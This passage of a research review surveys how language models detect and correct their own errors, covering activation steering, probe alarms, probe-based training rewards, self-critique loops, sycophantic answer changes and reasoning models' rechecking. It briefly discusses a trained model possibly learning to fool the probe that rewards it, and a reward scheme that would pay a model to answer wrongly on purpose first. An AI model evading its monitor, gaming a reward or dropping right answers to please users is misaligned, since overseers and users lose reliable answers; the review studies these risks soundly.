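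Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88% of the direction for these reasoning errors is shared with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Removing this direction from the hidden states fixed 131 answers and spoiled 177, a loss of 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. So the direction does affect the model's answers, unlike the purely diagnostic signal that Yuan and colleagues describe, but removing it does not reliably correct them.

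Liu did slightly better with a more flexible intervention, a small network trained to compute a different change for each hidden state. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. A result this strong would occur by chance about once in 40 tests (p = 0.025), and Liu ran more than 30, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### What the failures leave open

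All these studies took their directions from probes or averages, so they may have missed a better direction. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play a game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and may backtrack from dead ends. By the end of the reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. In addition to the usual directions, the researchers optimised a vector to make correct final answers more probable.

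Even that vector gave no consistent gain. In tests that steered the model's attention heads, its best result on 256 problems was five wrong answers corrected and three right answers spoiled. Steering at many points in the reasoning changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. So a wrong direction from the probe was not the only problem, at least in this model. There may be no single vector that improves reasoning on every problem, perhaps because each mistake needs a different repair.

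None of the steering tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and Roy and colleagues say their result may not carry over to larger ones. The methods they left untried include steering at several positions, switching off individual attention heads, and editing features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into more interpretable parts. Liu and Nwadike and colleagues have since tried multi-layer and repeated steering on small models, without success. Interventions that adapt to each hidden state remain mostly untested.

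Steering may also raise accuracy indirectly. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering models away from excessive reflection and switching between approaches led to more correct answers. Reasoning habits like these seem easier to change than correctness itself.

### Making a model retract

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) provides the best evidence that such a direction can have a useful effect. It studies retraction, where a model acknowledges straight after an answer, without being asked, that the answer is wrong. For example, when asked for a politician born in New York City, the model answers "Hillary Clinton", although it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind, mixed them with right ones, and let the model continue writing.

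Llama 3.1 8B retracted only about a quarter of the wrong answers. Yang and Jia had trained a probe on other true and false answers, and it predicted these retractions well but was much worse at predicting whether the answer was correct. They call what the probe reads the model's momentary belief. They argue that the model fails to retract a wrong answer because it treats the answer as true at that moment, even though it could contradict that answer when asked a separate question.

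They then steered the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for Llama on 601 wrong and 601 right answers. The last row is for a version of the model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 155 | 17 |
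| Steering towards "this is wrong" | 557 | 523 |
| Steering towards "this is right" | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, no steering | 508 | 142 |

Steering causes retraction, partly by making the model keep writing. Without steering, the model stopped immediately after the answer in 74% of cases. Steering it towards "this is wrong" cut that to 0.2%, so it went on to mention things like a birthplace. Patching showed that steering works mainly by changing the information that attention carries forward from the answer, and less by changing how much attention the answer receives.

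But a user would gain little from the steered model, because it retracts 87% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones. A system would still need a way to tell when to apply the steering, which was the original problem. Fine-tuning was far more selective, and it also made the original probe's readings more accurate.

Yang and Jia also report a case where steering led to right answers. They took 188 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each. Steering Llama towards "this is wrong" at that token and the nine before it produced a correct final answer in 37.8% of cases. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, and the download has to start over. The unsteered model calculated the time for the remaining 60%. The steered model began the same sentence, then added that the whole file had to be downloaded again.

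Steering in the opposite direction also fixed 17.6%, presumably because any disturbance will sometimes move a model away from a wrong line of reasoning. The direction therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points. This is a much better result than in any of the steering studies above, but it depended on another model to find the error. The test also included no correct solutions, so it can't show how often the same steering would make a correct solution wrong.

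### Using the signal as an alarm

A probe can trigger a different action when it fires, without changing the hidden states. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* on multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had planted a wrong result at an earlier step. Probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model variants. The same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance, at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

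The two results are compatible. The alarm went off in 96% to 100% of the problems with a planted error, including those where the model recovered on its own, so it couldn't separate the harmful errors from the harmless ones. A probe for bad input therefore differs from a probe for a bad answer, even when both are called error detection.

Goel and colleagues compared three responses to the alarm, on 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B:

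- Adding an instruction to recheck the work rescued no wrong answers and broke no right ones. (The paper's abstract describes this response as breaking about as many as it rescues, which doesn't match its detailed results.)
- Regenerating the previous step rescued 21 answers and broke 16.
- Sampling four versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest error score rescued 4 and broke 1.

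Regeneration had the larger net gain, five answers against three, but neither gain was distinguishable from chance on so few problems. The results also depended on the type of error. When the planted mistake was a wrong unit, regeneration corrected seven answers and made one right answer wrong. When it was a percentage taken the wrong way round, regeneration corrected two and made four wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling several versions corrected four answers and made none wrong, but it took roughly ten times as much computation.

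An alarm is more useful when it reflects the chance that the final answer is wrong. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues trained a classifier, LiLaVe, on hidden states from the last 16 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to mathematics problems (*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, 2025). Its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across five test sets. When they asked the model to revise every solution, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points. Revising only the solutions with low LiLaVe scores improved accuracy clearly on two of four datasets and slightly on the other two.

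This works because the flagged group contains a higher share of wrong answers. If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, it raises accuracy only when more than half the answers are wrong, and a good score can pick out such a group. The reported gains are somewhat overstated, because they use the best cut-off for each dataset, whereas a working system would have to choose its cut-off on other data. The cut-offs tried also included never revising, so the best one could not give a result below the starting accuracy.

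Liu's medical study also used its signal this way. A probe for correctness, applied after the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the best scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The signal is weak, but it helped where 29 attempts at steering had not. Asking the model for its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but required changing the prompt. A later section covers when to withhold an answer.

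### Rewarding a model with its own internal signal

Fine-tuning did better than steering in the retraction experiments, and training can also use the internal signal itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward for training Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a long answer and estimates whether each is invented. When a claim looks doubtful, the system prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct it. A second pair of probes scores the retraction or correction, and training rewards the model for high scores.

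The researchers report 58% fewer invented claims than with the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 come from the trained model inventing fewer claims on its own, 13 from claims it retracts or corrects, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text as the model writes, which reduces errors in the rest of the answer. Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the probes aren't running when the model answers.

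After training, the model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't merely become more cautious. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, which may account for a little of the improvement. The probes caught only 56% of the invented claims, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones they caught. The main attraction was the low cost. Probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the same judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

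Rewarding a model for a probe's reading could make the probe unreliable, because the model might learn to produce hidden states that score well whether or not the text is true. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. Training doesn't change the copy, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false text that the probe scores well.

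They found no sign of damage. After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's hidden states and the frozen copy's. Grading by Gemini, which has web access and doesn't rely on the probes, also showed less fabrication. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so this check would miss any mistakes Gemini makes consistently. The comparison of hidden states covers a single training run of 360 steps, and the researchers accept that further optimisation might lead the model to evade the probe.

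## Does a second pass over its own answer make a model more accurate?

A second pass makes some models more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others. It corrects some wrong answers but also changes some right answers to wrong ones, and a model that is usually right starts with far more right answers than wrong ones. Unlike steering, a second pass requires no access to hidden states, so anyone can try it by sending another prompt.

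### Answer, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a procedure that much later work has used or tested:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The same model sees the question and its answer, and writes a critique.
3. If the critique asks for no changes, or the loop has reached its limit, the current answer is final.
4. Otherwise the model sees all its earlier answers and critiques, writes a new answer, and returns to step 2.

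In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. According to the critique, this is slow, and the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum. The revised program uses the formula.

GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 points on average across seven tasks after up to four rounds of critiquing and revising their own answers. The largest gains came on tasks scored by preference. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first replies 25.4%. On school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems, so it had almost nothing to revise. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

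Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models' reasoning usually got worse when they reviewed their own answers. On 200 school word problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 right answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking a model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

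Some earlier experiments had looked better because they used the answer key to stop the revision loop as soon as the model was right, so revision could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answer key, but fell to 74.7% without it.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. One *Self-Refine* task asks for text that includes up to 30 given words, and the critique prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, compared with the 67.0% that *Self-Refine* had reported after revision. Revising these new answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

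A second pass also takes extra computation that a system could use for more first attempts instead. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of a model with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the vote reached 88.2%.

### When does revision pay?

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. Revision can correct only the remaining share, 1 − *a*, and can spoil only the share *a*. If *r* is the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate, then

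change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. With a recovery rate of 35%, revision corrects 17.5 of the 50 wrong answers on average. With a harm rate of 3%, it spoils 28.5 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy falls by 1.1 percentage points, although the model is more than ten times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. Accuracy would stay the same if the harm rate were 17.5/950, or about 1.8%.

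Revision stops improving accuracy when the model's starting accuracy reaches *r*/(*r* + *h*), the point where the change is zero. In this example, that is 92%. A model with the same two rates that started at 60% would gain 12.2 points.

This makes revision risky for models that are already accurate. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the recovery rate has to be more than 19 times the harm rate for revision to raise accuracy. At 99%, it has to be more than 99 times the harm rate. Revision can add at most 5 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second. A strong model can still benefit if it almost never spoils a right answer, so the harm rate should be measured first.

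### Twenty-nine models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of revision in 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. It lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Accuracy before revision was highest on BoolQ, between 78% and 91%, so the formula would predict the most losses there.

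The counts alone overstate the damage, because 12 of the 20 losses on BoolQ were under one point and many of those could be due to chance. In the largest loss, Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the grading program may have been unable to read its revised answers.

Zhang gives full counts for some of the models:

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Corrected | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) |
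|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The 8B model was over three times as likely to spoil a right answer, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell 1.1, because the 8B model had so few right answers to spoil. OLMo corrected a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model but still gained from revision because it rarely spoiled a right answer. But accuracy counts corrected and spoiled answers equally. If a spoiled answer counted three times as much as a corrected one, OLMo's 40 spoiled answers would outweigh its 96 corrections.

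Llama 3.1 8B's starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same benchmark in 2023. Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger model, also started low in Zhang's tests, at 21.2%. The first prompt probably left little room to work through the problem, in which case some of Llama's gain came from doing the calculation for the first time.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more new errors than corrections.

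Zhang also tested gates, small classifiers that decide whether to revise an answer using only features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, length and format. A gate has to predict whether revision will help, which is harder than predicting whether the answer is wrong, because many wrong answers stay wrong after revision. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while gating raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but gating left it at 56.1%. The median gain from gating over never revising was 0.5 percentage points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K.

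Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because it is unclear whether the test questions influenced the gates' settings. Only two of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark had complete records available for checking. The prompts and scoring rules also varied between models, and such details can turn a gain into a loss. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results but fell from about 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate set of runs. The study covers no commercial frontier models.

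### Tasks with something to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues found much better results on problems where a model can check its own answer (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026). One such problem, SAT, gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and asks for values that satisfy all of them. Finding such values is hard, but checking a proposed set only means going through the conditions one by one.

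Revision improved all five models on SAT. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. Gemini never did, which is how it could improve even from 97%.

On other tasks, the same models made many more of their answers worse. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 77% of its correct first answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 11.0% to 13.5%, because so few of its first answers were correct. After revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of the rest, so the second answer was not much better than a fresh attempt. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average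 score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy each kind of problem in a reasoning benchmark was to verify. Gains from revision were larger on the kinds rated easier, with a correlation of 0.65. The study didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so revision may not be the best use of the extra computation.

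A second pass can lower accuracy even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Output Critique* that one round of *Self-Refine* lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this game from 84.7% to 52.0%. The percentages fit a set of 98 puzzles in which the second pass corrected five wrong answers and made 37 correct ones wrong. Formatting problems may explain some of the drop. A related method that uses checklists lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 86.7% to exactly 0%, which bad arithmetic alone seems unlikely to explain.

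Rahmani and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task as a general template, listing its variables and constraints, and then solve the problem again. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 38.8% to 87.8%. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, but it kept most of its right answers.

### Why models miss their own errors

A critique can't help if the model overlooks the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because the errors are in their own text. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. For example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but if its own reply already begins with "The answer is 3", it stops there without correcting the mistake.

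Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 60 of 100 errors from the user, but after only 21 of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

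Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy after errors planted in its own answers rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. The blind spot probably comes from the training data. People write polished example answers for models, and the typical example in the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length, which the next section covers, had little or no blind spot in these tests.

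Steering also worked here, unlike most attempts in the previous section. Tsui averaged the difference in hidden states between errors in the model's reply and errors from the user, then subtracted it while the model processed its own error. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B then corrected more of the planted errors. This direction reflects whose text the model is reading, so the result doesn't contradict the failure of steering with directions for correctness.

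The 64.5% figure probably overstates how much a change of role would help in practice. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right one.

If the model's own conversation is part of the problem, a review in a new session might work better. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, after planting five errors in each. The score, called F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error:

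| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, sees only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, also sees the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat reviewing a second time in the old one. Its lead over a single review in the old session could be due to chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed that advantage too, but Song withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Even the best method found only 1.4 of the five planted errors on average.

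A new session also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Not One Belief* followed 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking again in the same conversation, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new session corrected none.

### Why more rounds can do damage

Repeated revision can help when a task has many separate requirements. In *Self-Refine*, a model had to write text that included up to 30 given words. Its average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds of revision, because it could add words it had missed in each round. When an answer is either right or wrong, each extra round gives the model another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

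Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured this in eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps and then judges whether the answer is right. If it judges the answer right, the process stops. Otherwise, it looks for the first faulty step, restarts from just before it, and judges the new answer. Over successive rounds, the models flagged a growing share of the remaining wrong answers, but the share of right answers they recognised as right fell sharply.

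Selection probably explains part of this collapse. Suppose a model accepts 75 of 100 right answers in the first round. Only the 25 it wrongly rejected go on to the next round. If it produces one of those answers again, it will probably reject it again, and each rejection is another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Limiting the process to one or two rounds would reduce this risk.

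Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By the formula above, a model with those rates gains accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below about 73%. The models did much better when the researchers told them which answers were wrong, so judging the answer was the main weakness. Finding the right step to restart from also mattered, because a restart from before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept the error in the text.

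### When the user pushes back

ChatGPT stood by a wrong answer when Schwartz asked it whether the Varghese case was real. Models also give up a right answer because a user doubts it. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that whether a second pass improves accuracy depends on how long a reply the model may write. Four models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B's reply was limited to 96 tokens, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it rose by 5.7 points. At the higher limit, the model changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones (13.6%, up from 8.4%), but it also corrected more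 of its wrong answers (43.2%, up from 12.3%).

Some of that gain may come from the written working rather than the challenge. Lee took the first answer from the probabilities of the four letters, before the model had written any working, whereas the second answer came after up to 1,024 tokens of it. A fair test would let the model write as much before its first answer. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had rated at least 90% probable.

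In *Not One Belief*, where the models gave short answers, a bare challenge made them abandon right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones. When the user named the right answer, the models corrected at least four times as many errors as when the user asked again or agreed with them. A plausible wrong answer from the user also persuaded them to give up right ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback did more harm than good in both models. "Are you sure?" made the Qwen model abandon right answers more often than an emotional appeal did, while the reverse was true of the Llama model, so results from testing one model's resistance may not apply to another.

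Lee found no easy way to stop models from abandoning right answers while still letting them correct wrong ones. A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Steering stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but it also cut the recovery rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then applied the steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. With this classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.81, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for a perfect classifier.

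## Do models trained to reason at length catch their own mistakes?

Models trained to reason at length catch some of their mistakes, mostly while they are still working towards a first answer. Once they have written an answer, they usually confirm it, even when it is wrong. On mathematics tests, checking after the first answer adds only a few points of accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that such models have little or no blind spot for errors planted in their own replies. But a planted error such as 1 + 1 = 3 is one the model would rarely make itself, while the reasoning that would have to catch its real errors has already missed them.

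### How training produces rechecking

Developers usually train models to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model writes many solutions to each problem. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. The program doesn't reward checking directly, but if solutions that contain "Wait, that can't be right" and a fresh start reach the right answer more often than others, training makes that pattern more common. Solutions also tend to get longer as training goes on. Smaller models often learn the same habits by imitating the output of larger ones.

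Models trained to reason at length check their work before answering. Such a model could generate the Varghese case in its reasoning, flag it as doubtful and drop it before the lawyer saw anything. But these models learn to check their work mostly on problems with answer keys, so the habit may carry over poorly to legal citations.

### Rewarding correction directly

A reward for the final answer alone doesn't distinguish a model that corrects itself from one that was right all along. Researchers have tried to reward correction as well, but such rewards are easy to design badly. Suppose a model answers twice and gets one point if its second answer is right, plus another if that answer improves on the first. Two right answers get one point, while a wrong answer followed by a right one gets two, so the model can score highest by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Without the bonus, it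 can give its best answer first and repeat it, and it never practises correcting anything.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues designed SCoRe (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) to avoid both outcomes. The first stage of training rewards the second answer and penalises first answers that drift from those of the original model, so the model practises on its own ordinary mistakes. The next stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second corrects a wrong first answer and a penalty when it spoils a right one. On competition mathematics, the trained Gemini model scored 60.0% with its first answers and 64.4% with its second. Before this training, a second attempt had lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points.

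S2R, a method from Ma and colleagues (2025), has the model write a verdict on each answer before it stops or tries again. One version rewards the model when its verdict agrees with the answer key, so it loses reward for rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one.

### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary reasoning models gain from rechecking. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, which had 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

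More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy is a better measure, because many of the candidates were already right and a good check should confirm a right answer. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first candidates, and the reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

A gain of a few percentage points from later reasoning can still matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later reasoning had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although some of the loss may have come from a detector that stopped the model too early. Stopping saved 30% of the tokens, which would not justify the extra errors where mistakes do serious harm.

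The definition of reflection also leaves out a lot of self-correction. If a model drops a minus sign and fixes it two lines later, before reaching any answer, the fix counts towards the first candidate. The study therefore separates the benefits of longer thinking from those of correcting a stated answer, and nearly all the improvement from training came from longer thinking. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's first candidates by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later candidates grew by 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

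Kang and colleagues also tested whether models learn to correct their mistakes from examples. They fine-tuned two small models on solutions to the same problems, varying the share that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, and training on a larger share of corrections did not raise that figure.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what the checks consist of. After a first answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, mostly repeated their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting rather than the mathematics. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Neither model often analyzed why an attempt had failed.

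Chen and colleagues then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct. They cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its approach. This fixed 43 of the 62, so the models can evidently do better than they do by default. But the researchers used the prompt only on answers they already knew were wrong, so the test doesn't measure how many right answers the prompt would spoil. Simply starting again might also have fixed some of the 62. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively without such help.

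*FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), reports a more pessimistic result. In five models and on two benchmarks, later solutions more often replaced a right first solution with a wrong one than the reverse. The recovery rate, calculated from their figures, was between 1% and 8%. The harm rate is unknown because the published shares leave out problems where both the first and later solutions were right.

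This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' result, even for the same model on the same test. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's later solutions did net harm on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, but Kang and colleagues found that stopping at the first candidate lowered its score there by 5.8 points. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer. Kang and colleagues' measure seems more useful because it is based on the answer the user receives.

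The "forest" in the title refers to the way one early error branches into others. When Jiang and colleagues corrected only the later errors, new ones kept appearing, but correcting the early error slowed their spread. They also inserted prompts that pointed out early errors to Qwen3-8B. The model properly corrected 67.1% of them during its first solution, but only about 5% during later solutions. In most of the other cases, it changed the wording and continued with the same faulty logic.

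### When backtracking can pay

Backtracking could in principle do far more than these models achieve. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) works out the conditions for this mathematically, treating long reasoning as a series of attempts, each made with the earlier failures still in the context.

Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Ruling out a wrong step removes every solution that continues from it, while ruling out one complete failed solution barely helps because there are many other ways to fail.

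In their mathematical account, each time the model rejects a step, the step's score falls by a fixed amount η:

new score = original score − η × (number of rejections)

Each rejection therefore multiplies the step's odds by e^(−η). Suppose the model gives the right next step a probability of 1% and a single wrong alternative 99%. With η = 1, five rejections reduce the odds of the wrong step from 99:1 to about 0.67:1, so the right step becomes more likely. Independent sampling would need about 100 attempts on average to find the right step. Wolf and colleagues derive the best value of η, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) when a rejection identifies the first wrong step with probability *p*. A value of 1 is therefore best for a model that identifies the first wrong step about 73% of the time.

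If the model can locate early mistakes, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as

nW × (m + log(1/γ) ÷ (pη))

Here *n* is the number of steps, *W* the number of possible next steps, *m* the number of times a mistake must recur before the model can locate it, and γ the lowest probability the model gives to continuing correctly. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on the length of the solution. If the attempts are independent, their number can grow exponentially with *n*.

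The model must meet three demanding conditions. It must give the right steps some probability to begin with, so backtracking can't supply a fact the model lacks. It must also find the earliest error. If it eliminates all the errors in the second half of a 30-step solution before rejecting any earlier step, its chance of getting the first step right can stay the same for more than 32,000 attempts. Finally, it must not restart from a point it has already rejected.

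Endorsing steps is riskier than rejecting them. Wolf and colleagues prove that raising the probability of a wrong step lowers the chance of success. If real models respond to their own confirmations in this way, a check that confirms a wrong answer could do harm as well as waste tokens.

The tests of the theory used small models. Qwen3-4B often located a planted error exactly, though sometimes only several steps after it occurred. In another test, Wolf and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and sampled new continuations from each point. In successful solutions, the share of continuations that reached the right answer generally rose as the reasoning progressed. Some rise was unavoidable because these solutions all ended in a right answer, so the effects of individual corrections are more informative. Most corrections changed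 the chance of success only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Many failed solutions kept returning to steps that the model had already rejected.

### Is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

Rechecking can't help much if the model has already settled on its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked for the moment when this happens. They gave Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required several lines of working before a verdict. At each token they compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

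δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model was counted as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and never favoured the other answer afterwards. For the question about even sums, the model committed on average 17 tokens before its verdict, which came at about token 43. For the question about whether one sum exceeded another, it committed 31 tokens before the verdict, about five tokens into its response.

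On the comparison task, the model got about ten of 64 questions wrong. In eight of those, it committed to the wrong answer before stating it and didn't correct it in the text in between. These commitments came 19 tokens before the stated answer on average, which is later than usual. A late commitment might therefore be a weak warning sign, but eight cases are too few to tell.

This result doesn't establish that long reasoning is mostly for show. The questions needed very little working, and hard problems that take thousands of tokens may give quite different results. Some of the 17 tokens may also come after the model has finished the sum and is only filling in the required lines. The definition works backwards from the final answer, so it excludes any earlier preference that the model later abandoned.

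### Newer models

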